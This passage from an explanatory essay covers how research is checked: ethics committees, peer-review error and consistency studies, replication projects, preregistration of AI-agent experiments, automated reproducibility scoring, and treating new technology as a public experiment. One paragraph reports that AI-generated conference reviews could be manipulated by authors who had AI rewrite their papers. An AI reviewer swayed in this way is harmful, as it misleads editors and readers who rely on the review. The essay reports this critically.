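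Review by a single committee also leaves fewer chances to catch a study's flaws. If each committee had a 60% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw, at least one of five working independently would notice it 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). The real gain from extra committees is smaller, because they all read the same documents and tend to miss the same things. Still, a local committee may know its hospital better than an outside one does. GAO interviewed four university or hospital committees that also reviewed studies for other institutions, and none made routine visits to those institutions' research sites.

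### Does review find errors at acceptable cost?

The argument from uncertainty holds only if an independent check finds some errors without imposing too great a burden. Committees do ask for changes, but nobody has measured how many of these prevent harm. For surveys, record studies and the observation of routine care, the burden was often too great, at least when every site reviewed the same plan. Such studies can do little physical harm, and the repeated reviews took months and thousands of hours with hardly any visible benefit. Exemptions and review by a single committee are reasonable responses.

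For trials of new drugs or operations, the case for review depends on history and judgment more than on measurement. Doctors did terrible things when nobody could refuse them permission, and preventing one disaster could justify many hours of meetings. That is a good reason to keep the committees, but it does not show that their present procedures are the best way to find a dangerous flaw. Giving committees mock protocols to review could test this at little cost and without risk to patients.

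## What does peer review catch, and what does it miss?

Medical journals have already given their peer reviewers the kind of test that GAO suggested for ethics committees. They sent out manuscripts with planted errors, and reviewers found, on average, between a quarter and a third of the errors. Whether that is good enough depends on what readers need peer review for.

A hospital doctor who reads that a new tablet prevents strokes cannot repeat the trial, and she may lack the time or the statistical training to check the analysis. The author knows the work best but has an interest in its acceptance, because publications bring grants and promotions. Authors also tend to overrate their chances. In 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked authors how likely their papers were to get in. The median answer was about 70%, but the conference accepted only about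 26%, according to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

Editors therefore ask other specialists. Unlike the members of an ethics committee, peer reviewers all come from the author's own field. Smith (2006), who edited the British medical journal BMJ for 13 years, points out in *Peer review* that somebody who does exactly the same kind of research as the author is probably a direct competitor.

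### How peer review became standard

Henry Oldenburg, who started the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665, kept tight control of the journal himself. Many people believe that he asked experts which papers to print, and that peer review is therefore as old as the scientific journal. Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, traces this story to a 1971 article by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton, who had misunderstood or misdated some of Oldenburg's letters.

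The Royal Society began to use written referees' reports in the 1830s. William Whewell, who proposed them, wanted two fellows to report on each paper in public. He and the mathematician John Lubbock went first, and they disagreed so strongly that they struggled to write anything both would sign. The society kept the reports but made them confidential. It repeatedly denied that publication in its journals guaranteed the truth of the research, but authors came to treat it as a badge of prestige anyway, according to Cambridge University Press' *What does peer review do?*

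Until the Second World War, a journal could be respected without using referees. In 1936, Albert Einstein withdrew a paper from the *Physical Review* because the editor had shown it to a specialist before printing it. *Nature* did not consult outside referees systematically until 1973, according to Baldwin in The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Rise of Peer Review* (2018).

After 1945, editors had more papers than they could judge alone. In the 1950s, the board of *Science* complained about refereeing hundreds of papers itself and began sending them to outside referees. Government funding of research also brought demands for public control. US federal spending on it grew 25-fold between 1948 and 1953, and by the mid-1970s three members of Congress were attacking the National Science Foundation for funding projects they considered frivolous, such as a study of stress in rats and monkeys. At hearings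 in 1975, scientists answered that only other scientists could judge such work, and one witness called their review "indispensable". The foundation kept control of its grants. Baldwin argues that this is how peer review became a mark of scientific legitimacy. Hardly anyone had yet tested how well it worked.

### What reviewers see

A reviewer can tell from a manuscript that the comparison was unfair or that another explanation fits the results equally well. But she did not watch the experiment and rarely sees the raw data. Smith calls reviews in which somebody asks for the data and repeats the analysis "vanishingly rare". The BMJ reserved the right to demand raw data and used it once or twice, but found that checking the data was difficult, slow and expensive.

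Reviewers have to trust that the events in the manuscript took place, so they are better at judging an argument than at detecting fraud. Invented patients look like real ones in a table of averages, and a clever fraudster can even make the results fit the argument better than honest results would. *Peer Review: Publication’s Gold Standard* cites two fraudulent stem cell papers by Hwang Woo-Suk, published in *Science*, as an example of the system's failure.

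When reviewers do catch fraud, it may be by luck. Vijay Soman reviewed a paper for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, criticized it, and copied some of its paragraphs into a manuscript that he submitted to another journal as his own work. That journal happened to send the manuscript for review to the boss of the author he had copied. Investigators later found that Soman had also invented data and patients.

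Reviewers also miss faults that are visible on the page. A program called SCIgen strings together scientific-sounding nonsense, and some of its papers ended up in peer-reviewed journals, according to *The Peer Review Process*. *The present and future of peer review* cites a figure that 18% of statistical results in psychology journals contain reporting errors. A reader can often detect such an error by recalculating the result from the numbers beside it.

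Still, reviewers improve some papers. Researchers who compared manuscripts of randomized trials before and after review found that reviewers had persuaded authors to tone down their conclusions and describe the randomization more clearly. But reviewers had also asked some authors to add unplanned analyses, which make chance findings more likely.

### Planted errors

In 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues published a test of the BMJ's reviewers. They inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who responded found an average of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

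The journal then tested whether training would help. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. Each reviewer was to assess three papers, each containing nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the next two. Training made little difference. Cochrane reached a similar conclusion from ten trials in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, though it had little confidence in most of the evidence.

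Editors usually consult more than one reviewer, which helps. If each of three reviewers independently had a 29% chance (2.58/9) of finding any given error, at least one would find it 1 − 0.71³, or about 64%, of the time. All three would then miss about three of the nine major errors. They would probably miss more in practice because reviewers, like ethics committees, tend to miss the same things.

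Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, objected that such counts underestimate reviewers. She had unknowingly reviewed the paper used in the eight-error study. She told the BMJ that it was probably beyond repair, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely, but the editors never asked her to. An editor needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper, so a reviewer who stops at three has done her job. Smith replied that some of the planted errors concerned interpretation, and that most reviewers still missed most errors.

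Greenhalgh's objection is convincing for reviewers who recommended rejection, but not for the others. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not reject the papers noticed fewer errors, and that fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomization, which alone can make a trial's result worthless. These reviewers cannot have missed it because they stopped reading once they had seen enough to reject the paper, since they did not reject it.

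### The same papers judged twice

Without planted errors, nobody knows the right verdict on a paper, but researchers can still test whether reviewers agree. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes how the organizers of NeurIPS had two independent committees judge about a tenth of the submissions in 2014. The 2021 organizers repeated the experiment with more papers and did not tell the committees when a paper had a duplicate.

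| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Same figure if both committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee contradicted | 49% | 51% |
| Rejections that the other committee contradicted | 18% | 15% |

The rate of disagreement expected by chance depends on how many papers the committees accept. In 2021 they accepted 22.7% on average, so two committees choosing at random would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35%, of papers. The real committees disagreed less often, but mostly because they agreed on what to reject. Only 99 of the 882 papers were accepted by both committees. The agreements also include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without these, the committees disagreed on 27% of papers.

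The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

Cortes and Lawrence attribute much of the disagreement to taste. They corrected the 2014 scores for harsh and lenient reviewers, and estimated that about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. Seven years later, they checked how often the papers had been cited. Among accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with lower scores tended to have fewer citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good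 ones. This may be too harsh, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation is harder to detect in a narrow range. Citations also measure a paper's influence rather than whether its findings are true.

Two committees that split on a paper may have agreed that it was correct and disagreed about whether it was interesting, so a split decision does not mean that the paper is wrong. Perfect agreement would not prove that reviewers judge well, either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would agree, but not because they had made good choices.

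Disagreement on this scale also makes older evidence of bias harder to interpret. The psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 published papers from prestigious institutions, replaced the names of the authors and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted the papers to the journals that had published them. The journals recognized three and rejected eight of the other nine for poor quality. Peters and Ceci blamed bias against obscure institutions, but journals that reject most submissions might have rejected many of these papers on a second review even under the real authors' names.

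### More papers and fewer willing reviewers

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014 and 9,122 in 2021. *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (Lee, 2026) reports that the number of journal papers has grown exponentially since 1990, while reviewers have become harder to find. Between 2013 and 2016, the rates at which reviewers accepted invitations and completed reviews fell below 50%. Language models have since made papers easier to write, and dishonest researchers can use the models to fabricate text, images and data.

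*Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) describes a "review death spiral" in which overworked reviewers make more mistakes, which encourages people to submit more bad papers. Suppose a weak paper has a 5% chance of acceptance. Someone who submits 20 machine-written ones can expect to publish one. If the extra work makes reviewers careless and the chance rises to 10%, that person can expect to publish two, and has a reason to submit 20 more.

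AI now writes some reviews. Hullman reports an experiment by Joachim Baumann and colleagues on reviews for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. The AI-generated reviews were less diverse than human ones, and authors could manipulate them by having AI rewrite the paper. Baumann and colleagues want a moratorium on AI-generated reviews until developers can show that the reviews are diverse and resist this manipulation.

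### Automated screening

The case for automated screening is that software can do checks reviewers have no time for, such as looking up every reference, searching for plagiarism and rerunning the author's code. Lee describes a tool, CORE-Agent, that tests whether a study's code and data reproduce its results, and a project testing whether language models can detect numerical and methodological errors. Such tools might well have caught some of the reporting errors in psychology journals, though not mistakes in the data themselves.

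Hullman accepts these uses, which she calls integrity filtering. Real citations are a basic requirement, but a paper that has them may still be worthless. She objects to what she calls epistemic filtering, in which software uses signs of rigour to judge a paper's scientific value. Researchers have proposed several such signs, including whether the authors preregistered their analysis (publicly recorded their plan for it before collecting data) and whether the result still holds after small changes in method.

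She first argues that these signs can mislead. An AI model may outscore other models every time a test is repeated because the test questions leaked into its training data. The result is stable, but the claim that the model is better is false. Requiring preregistration would also penalize exploratory research, in which researchers do not yet know what they are looking for.

If software rewards preregistration and stable results, authors will also adapt by putting more effort into these and less into things it cannot measure, such as better theory. Lee gives the journal impact factor as a precedent. Librarians first used this citation-based metric to decide which journals to buy, but it later became a controversial measure of individual articles and their authors.

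Hullman doubts that the usual safeguard, letting a human make the final decision, is enough, because people who lack the time or expertise to check a warning tend to rely on it too much. She would allow the tools, but wants their developers to state what each sign is supposed to indicate, which decision it should affect, how it can fail and how authors are likely to exploit it.

A defender of automated screening could reply that human reviewers also rely on poor signs of quality, so software only has to do better than a tired reviewer. Smith admits that the BMJ published a paper by the philosopher Karl Popper, although he was unimpressed by it, because "the power of the name was too strong". The defender's reply is fair, but a good paper that one committee rejects may succeed with another, whereas it would fail everywhere if every journal used the same software and that software rejected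 it. The case for automating checks on citations and code is therefore much stronger than the case for letting software rank papers.

### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, and 300 of them contain an error that would mislead anyone who acted on them. The journal accepts 30% of the sound manuscripts but, because its reviewers catch some errors, only 15% of the flawed ones. It publishes 210 sound papers and 45 flawed ones, so peer review has reduced the share that are flawed from 30% of submissions to about 18% of published papers.

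But researchers whose papers are rejected can try other journals. If they all keep trying until one accepts them, and never correct anything, every flawed paper is eventually published and the share returns to 30%. In practice, researchers correct some errors and abandon some papers, so the actual share is somewhere in between. Cortes and Lawrence found where 680 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 eventually appeared.

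Acceptance by a careful journal therefore gives readers some protection against gross error, but it is weak evidence that a claim is safe to act on. It may be enough for a scientist deciding what to study next, since she would lose only a few months' work if the claim were wrong. A hospital about to change how it treats thousands of patients needs stronger evidence. When a company applies to license a drug, the FDA can inspect the records and raw data behind the application, and sometimes does.

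## Why must results be reproducible before others act on them?

A published result can mislead a hospital even if neither the researchers nor the reviewers made a mistake. Some studies find an effect by chance. Nobody can tell which ones from the manuscript or the raw data, so somebody has to collect new data to find out.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Each study has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, so the researchers find 80 of the true effects. They use the usual 5% significance threshold, so 45 of the 900 false hypotheses produce a positive result by chance. This means 80 of the 125 positive results, or 64%, are true. If the studies are smaller and have 20% power, the researchers find 20 true effects and the same 45 false ones, so 31% of their positive results are true.

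John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist, gave the general formula in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). Let R be the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that researchers test, α the threshold and 1 − β the power. The share of positive findings that are true is then

(1 − β)R / [(1 − β)R + α]

In the example R is 100/900, and the formula gives 64% again.

Selective reporting adds more false positives. A researcher whose main result is negative may try other outcomes or drop some patients until something looks significant. Ioannidis used u for the share of negative results that become positive this way. In the formula, 1 − β becomes 1 − β + uβ, and α becomes α + u(1 − α). If u is 20%, the researchers in the example report 4 of the 20 true effects they had missed, but also 171 more false ones. Only 28% of their positive results are then true.

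The last two rows of the table assume that a second team repeats every positive study at 80% power and reports whatever it finds.

| | True positives | False positives | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% power | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 20% power | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| 80% power, selective reporting | 84 | 216 | 28% |
| 80% power, after replication | 64 | about 2 | 97% |
| Selective reporting, after replication | 67 | 11 | 86% |

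The claim in the title of Ioannidis's paper, that most published research findings are false, does not follow from the formula alone, because nobody knows how many of the hypotheses in a field are true. If half of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, 94% of the positive results would be true even before any replication. Replication also helps less if both teams make the same mistake, such as using the same faulty blood test.

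### Studies too weak to justify their risks

A study too small to answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing, and its results can mislead. In the smaller version of the stimulant trial, a difference must reach about 28 percentage points to count as significant, but the drug actually reduces serious mistakes by only 20 points. Any significant positive result would therefore exaggerate the benefit.

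If researchers never publish a negative result, they can waste the sacrifice of their participants, even in a large trial. Another team may then give the same useless drug to new patients because it does not know the drug has already been tried.

A small study can still be worthwhile if other researchers can combine it with similar ones, which may be the only option for a rare disease. But the combined result will be too favourable unless researchers publish the negative studies too.

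### What happened when researchers repeated published studies

In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published the results of repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). The replications found effects about half as large as the originals.

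Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) reported a larger project in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. They tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They selected papers at random from journals in six fields, including economics, education and psychology, but could attempt only replications that were feasible and that some team was willing to do. Other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

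Tyner and colleagues' main test of replication was a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. By this test, 55% of the claims replicated, or 49% if each paper counts equally. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, which means the share of variation in an outcome that it accounts for fell from about 6% to 1%. Some of this drop was predictable, because the project selected only positive results, which are more likely than others to be too large by chance.

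The success rate also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the old and new data, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. The lowest came from asking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error, so a replication could fail by finding a larger effect. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) found that one original study and one replication are often too little evidence for a definite verdict under any of these definitions. Methods that combined both studies and corrected for bias in the original found evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of the pairs.

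Laboratory biology has similar problems. For *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2026) asked laboratories across Brazil to repeat experiments from the country's life-science papers. The team chose three common types of experiment so that enough laboratories could take part, according to eLife's *How replicable is biomedical science in Brazil?* In the team's first results, released in 2025, between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria it used.

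A failed replication does not prove the original finding wrong, because the second study may have been too weak to detect a real effect. In the example with 80% power, 64% of the positive findings are true. If a replication with 80% power fails, the chance that the original finding is true drops to 27%. If a replication with 20% power fails, that chance drops only to 60%, so we learn almost nothing from the second study.

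The setting may also have changed since the original study. Tyner and colleagues ask how to repeat a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as an example. A new team could use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on why Obama mattered to the original claim. In 2016, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues objected that some replications in the 2015 project had changed too much. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. This is a fair criticism of that replication, but such changes probably do not explain most of the failures. Researchers in the Many Labs 5 project later repeated ten of the disputed studies with plans that experts had reviewed and improved, and the effects were hardly any larger.

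Even if a replication failed because the setting changed, the original result is less useful to others. If an effect disappears when a study is repeated in another country or decade, a hospital or government cannot assume that it will occur in its own setting.

*Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that nobody can call a replication rate low without an agreed target. Tyner and colleagues suggest that policy and practice may need a higher rate than exploratory research. How much higher depends on the stakes. On average, acting on a finding does more good than harm if the odds that it is true are greater than the harm if it is false divided by the benefit if it is true. In the first example, the odds are 80 to 45, so acting is worthwhile only if the possible harm is less than about 1.8 times the benefit. After a successful replication, acting is worthwhile even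 if the possible harm is up to 28 times the benefit. Doctors could therefore reasonably adopt the Michigan checklist on much weaker evidence than they would need for a drug that might damage the liver.

### Preregistration, registered reports and shared data

Preregistration deters selective reporting by making it visible. Readers could see, for instance, that the cardiologist had changed the point at which she counted strokes. Preregistration also stops researchers from presenting a pattern they noticed in the data as one they had predicted. Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more negative results than other studies. We would expect this if preregistration works, though careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister.

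A negative result can still go unseen if journals refuse to publish it. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Some of this gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

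Neither practice helps much if nobody compares the paper with the plan. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams checked 64 recent articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams found 50 cases of preregistration, and in 42 of these the researchers had departed from the plan. In 17 of the 42, they disclosed none of the changes. A change can be sensible, for instance if the planned test doesn't suit the data, but readers can't judge a change they don't know about.

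Sharing data and code exposes other errors, such as coding mistakes and wrongly copied numbers. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) could get data from authors for only 24% of 600 papers. They tested 143 papers, some with data rebuilt from other sources. About 54% reproduced exactly and 74% at least approximately. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the approximate rate was 91% when authors had shared both data and code, and 38% when the team had to rebuild the data.

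Journals can improve on this by making authors share their data and code. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, examined 110 articles from journals with this requirement and could reproduce more than 85% of the claims. But authors often share only the last stage of their work. In the psychology journal, the teams could fully reproduce 58% of articles from the final dataset but only 28% from the raw data, because they often lacked the instructions for cleaning it.

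Shared data also let others test whether a conclusion depends on one analyst's choices. The Center for Open Science describes a project in which at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, found no effect or an inconclusive result 24% of the time, and found the opposite effect 2% of the time.

### Why results about AI systems are hard to reproduce

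A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Researchers can account for this by reporting an average over many runs, but repeating the experiment also requires the same model. Companies withdraw old models and sometimes change a model's behaviour without changing its name. A psychologist who repeats a study a year later can recruit similar people, but an AI researcher may find that the only model she tested no longer exists. Vaccaro recommends keeping complete records of what the researchers asked and what the model answered. These records let others check the analysis, but not repeat the experiment.

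Leakage of test data into training, which Hullman warned about, is more deceptive because the result may still reproduce. Suppose engineers train a program to detect pneumonia on X-rays, and some patients have one X-ray in the training set and another in the test set. The program may recognize the patients rather than the disease. Anyone who reruns the code will get the same high score, and only X-rays from new patients will reveal the problem. In 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted 294 papers, across 17 fields, in which researchers had found leakage.

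Even a genuine score may not support the claim that people act on. *From Model Performance to Claim* (Kou, 2024) distinguishes getting the same performance from being able to make the same claim. Its hypothetical example is a system that detects misinformation with 95% accuracy and reduces moderators' workload. A second team might find only 85% accuracy but still see the workload fall. Or the system could be accurate but save no work because moderators recheck all its decisions. A company deciding whether to buy the system mostly needs to know whether it reduces workload, so somebody has to test that too.

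### Vaccaro's case for preregistering experiments with AI agents

Michelle Vaccaro, a researcher at MIT, studies experiments in which AI models do the tasks psychologists give people. Some researchers use the models as cheap substitutes for human subjects. Others want to know how AI agents will behave when they negotiate or manage money for someone.

One researcher tested how much her own choices could affect a result by measuring anchoring in AI models. Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, combining nine models, three general instructions, three distances between the number and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for extreme answers. On her scale, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged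 from below zero to above one. Depending on the versions chosen, one researcher could report that three models from different companies consistently show human-like anchoring, and another could report none.

The demonstration shows that researchers could choose their conclusions this way, but not that they do. Some of the variation may also be real, since models may differ in how prone they are to anchoring. But a reader who sees only three of the 2,430 results cannot tell real variation from selective reporting.

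The temptation to try many versions of an experiment and report only the one that worked is greater when experiments are cheap. A psychologist who wants to try 20 versions has to recruit people for each, whereas an AI researcher can run all 20 for pennies. If there is no effect, and the versions are independent with a 5% false positive rate each, the chance that at least one gives a positive result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

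Under Vaccaro's proposal, researchers would register the exact model version, its settings, the full text of every prompt and their rules for handling refusals. They would also disclose earlier trial runs, including how many prompts and models they had tried. If they planned to test several models, they would have to report results for all of them. They could still explore freely if they labelled the results as exploratory.

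The economist John Horton and colleagues see little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that researchers should preregister such an experiment because it is so cheap and quick, since nothing else discourages them from trying versions until one works. She argues that sharing code is not enough, because it reproduces the version that worked without revealing the ones the researcher abandoned. If any single version is arbitrary, researchers can register a range of versions and a rule for combining the results. This is probably the best form of her proposal, because running the full range takes little money or time.

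Vaccaro's answer to cheating is less convincing. A researcher could run thousands of versions privately, register the one that worked and then run it again. Vaccaro would require researchers to state that they have not begun collecting data, and she thinks a public record makes lying riskier. But many psychologists failed to disclose changes that anyone could find by reading their plans, and private trial runs may leave no public trace. A stronger safeguard would be to have an independent team run the registered experiment on questions the researcher had not seen.

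### Can AI assess reproducibility?

*ARA* (Riehl, Marin and colleagues, 2026) describes Agentic Reproducibility Assessment, an automated screening tool. It uses a language model to turn a paper into a diagram linking the data to the methods, experiments and results. The model then rates each part from 1, if the necessary information is missing, to 4, if someone could rebuild that part from the description.

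The system combines these ratings into a content score and calculates a structural score from the links in the diagram. For example, a graph that no described experiment could have produced lowers the structural score. The overall score is the square root of the product of the two scores, so good descriptions cannot fully compensate for missing links. A paper with a content score of 0.9 and a structural score of 0.4 gets 0.6, slightly less than the two scores' average of 0.65.

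Riehl and colleagues tested ARA on 213 articles from ReScience C, a journal devoted to reproducing computational research, and on two smaller collections. They compared its ratings with those of people, many of whom had tried to reproduce the work. ARA was about 61% accurate on all three collections, but on ReScience C and one of the others it scored only 12% to 13% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A system can have high accuracy and a low F1 if it does well on common ratings and badly on rare ones. For example, if 90 of 100 papers are reproducible, a program that rates every paper reproducible is 90% accurate but misses all 10 that aren't.

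On ReScience C, ARA's ratings differed from the human ones by an average of 1.05 points on the four-point scale, and they were usually too high. If the human ratings were evenly spread, a program that gave every paper a 3 would be off by an average of one point. Riehl and colleagues also found that ARA's scores were fairly stable across repeated runs, but this doesn't show that the scores were accurate, since a program that always gave a 3 would be perfectly stable too.

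ARA reads only the paper and runs no code, so it cannot detect a bug or invented data. Riehl and colleagues note that this puts ARA at a disadvantage in the comparison, because people who try to reproduce a study find problems that its text does not reveal. They propose ARA as a supplement to human review. It could be useful before publication, when authors can still add a missing setting or explain how they cleaned their data. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio found that teams working from the final dataset could fully reproduce 88% of articles with clear instructions and about half of the others, though authors who write clear instructions may also write better code.

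The Center for Open Science reports that two groups of human forecasters correctly predicted whether findings would hold up in new data 76% and 78% of the time, while none of three automated methods was consistently effective. Newer models may do better, but a forecast cannot replace a replication when patients' safety depends on the finding.

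## Is releasing a new technology an experiment on the public?

Some effects of a technology appear only after large numbers of people have used it for years, so no earlier study can find them. Several writers conclude that whoever introduces such a technology is experimenting on the public, even if no one calls it that. Nobody can repeat a society's first decades with the car the way a second team can repeat a drug trial with new patients.

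The philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger argued in a 1983 textbook, *Ethics in Engineering*, that releasing a new technology is an experiment on the public. Engineers never know exactly how a design will wear or how people will use it, and they learn much of this only after release. Martin and Schinzinger thought the public should therefore have the right to informed consent, as medical subjects do. In 1994, the sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer described society as a laboratory and focused on risks that nobody can predict.

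Van de Poel, who built on this work, calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of operating it. Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, was experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be proven in one respect and experimental in another. Operators have run nuclear reactors for more than 50 years, but 50 years is very little experience of storing waste that must be kept safe for up to 10,000 years.

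### Collingridge's dilemma

A society that has to learn a technology's effects by using it may learn them too late. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not know what it will do. By the time they know, they depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. When cars were rare, a town could easily have kept them out of its centre, but few people foresaw the traffic and smog. When these problems became obvious, many families had already bought houses they could reach only by car.

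Most attempts to escape the dilemma rely on predicting a technology's effects earlier. Van de Poel thinks prediction is worthwhile, but that it will always miss some effects and can draw attention to thrilling but improbable dangers. His example is "grey goo", Eric Drexler's scenario in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on the planet. Drexler later said this was unlikely and that other worries about nanotechnology deserved more attention.

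Van de Poel favors introducing a technology gradually, watching what happens and correcting it. He takes the idea partly from Karl Popper, who favored small reforms that people can learn from over revolutions. Drug developers do something similar when they test a drug on a few volunteers before testing it on many. Going slowly makes the dilemma less severe but does not remove it, because some problems appear only when a technology is widely used. For example, a town that admits only 50 cars will learn about accidents but not about traffic jams.

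### Van de Poel's 16 conditions

Van de Poel asks when such an experiment is acceptable. He adapts the research codes to technology with the same four principles he used to compare those codes.

To avoid harm:

1. There is no other reasonable way, such as a laboratory or field test, to learn about the risks and benefits.
2. Someone monitors the data and the risks while protecting people's privacy.
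3. Those in charge are able and willing to change or stop the experiment.
4. They contain the risks as far as they reasonably can.
5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more.
6. They keep the set-up flexible and avoid locking society into the technology.
7. They do not weaken society's resilience, meaning its ability to cope with surprises.

To do good:

8. It is reasonable to expect some benefit to society.
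9. It is clear who is responsible for setting up, running, monitoring, evaluating, changing and stopping the experiment.

To respect autonomy:

10. The subjects know about the experiment.
11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it.
12. The subjects can influence how it starts, runs and ends.
13. The subjects can withdraw.

To be just:

14. The experiment leaves out vulnerable people, gives them extra protection or benefits them in particular.
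15. The possible harms and benefits fall fairly on different groups.
16. Any harm is reversible or, failing that, the people harmed receive compensation.

Van de Poel drops the Common Rule's comparison of risks with benefits, because nobody knows enough about an experimental technology to make it. His substitute, condition 8, is weak, since almost any company can reasonably expect its product to benefit someone. Most of the protection therefore comes from the first seven conditions, which limit the damage if that expectation is wrong. Condition 9 is there because a new technology has no single investigator. Engineers, companies and governments all take part, and each can assume that another is watching for trouble.

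Van de Poel regards each condition as an obligation that stronger moral reasons can override, and he expects people to revise the list as they use it. This makes the framework adaptable but also easier to evade, because a company in a hurry will usually find a reason it considers strong enough to override a condition.

### Approval in place of consent

Van de Poel gives up individual consent partly because it may be impossible to find everyone whom a technology will affect. Even if everyone could be found, requiring each person's consent would let any one of them veto the technology, however large the benefit to everyone else. Such a veto matters less in medicine, where a patient who refuses a drug mostly affects only herself. A nuclear plant, however, exposes all its neighbours to the risk of a meltdown, including those who did not agree to it. Consent also requires information about the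 risks, and for an experimental technology some of that information does not exist.

Martin and Schinzinger had tried to keep the consent requirement by letting a group of representatives consent on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel asks whether the group would have to be unanimous, which would give each representative a veto. If a majority is enough, the minority has not consented, and he thinks it would be more honest to call the majority's decision a different way of respecting autonomy rather than consent.

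When an elected body approves a technology, it can also consider the long-range effects that ethics committees must ignore. Unlike those committees, a parliament or city council has the authority to decide whether a town should accept driverless cars.

Van de Poel recognizes the main danger, which is that a majority will sacrifice a minority for its own benefit. The Tuskegee study shows that this danger is realistic, since an elected government's health service ran it in a state that kept most Black citizens from voting. He relies on the conditions about influence, withdrawal and fairness to prevent such abuse, but the right to withdraw brings back the problem he was trying to solve. People who live beside a reactor can withdraw from the risk only if they move away or the operator shuts it down, and a right to have it shut down would give each of them a veto again.

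Lack of information is as much a problem for a parliament as for a patient. Van de Poel could answer that a parliament can attach conditions, ask for reports and change its mind, so it doesn't need to know everything at the start. This is a good answer if the parliament does review its decision. It is weaker when the effects cross borders or last for centuries, because many of the people at risk can't vote for that parliament.

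### People who cannot opt out

*Prototype Ethics* (Mollen, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, examines real-world research, in which somebody deliberately tests a technology in the streets, homes or online services where people are meant to use it. Van de Poel's conditions apply more broadly, to any little-tried technology, even if nobody is studying it.

One of his examples is Stratumseind, a street of bars in the Dutch city of Eindhoven. After an initial laboratory study, researchers tested coloured lighting there for two years to see whether it made people less aggressive. Someone invited to a laboratory can refuse and still go out for a drink, but once the lights were on the street, people could avoid taking part only by staying away. Mollen calls this "coupling", meaning that two options that used to be independent become a package that a person must accept or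 refuse as a whole.

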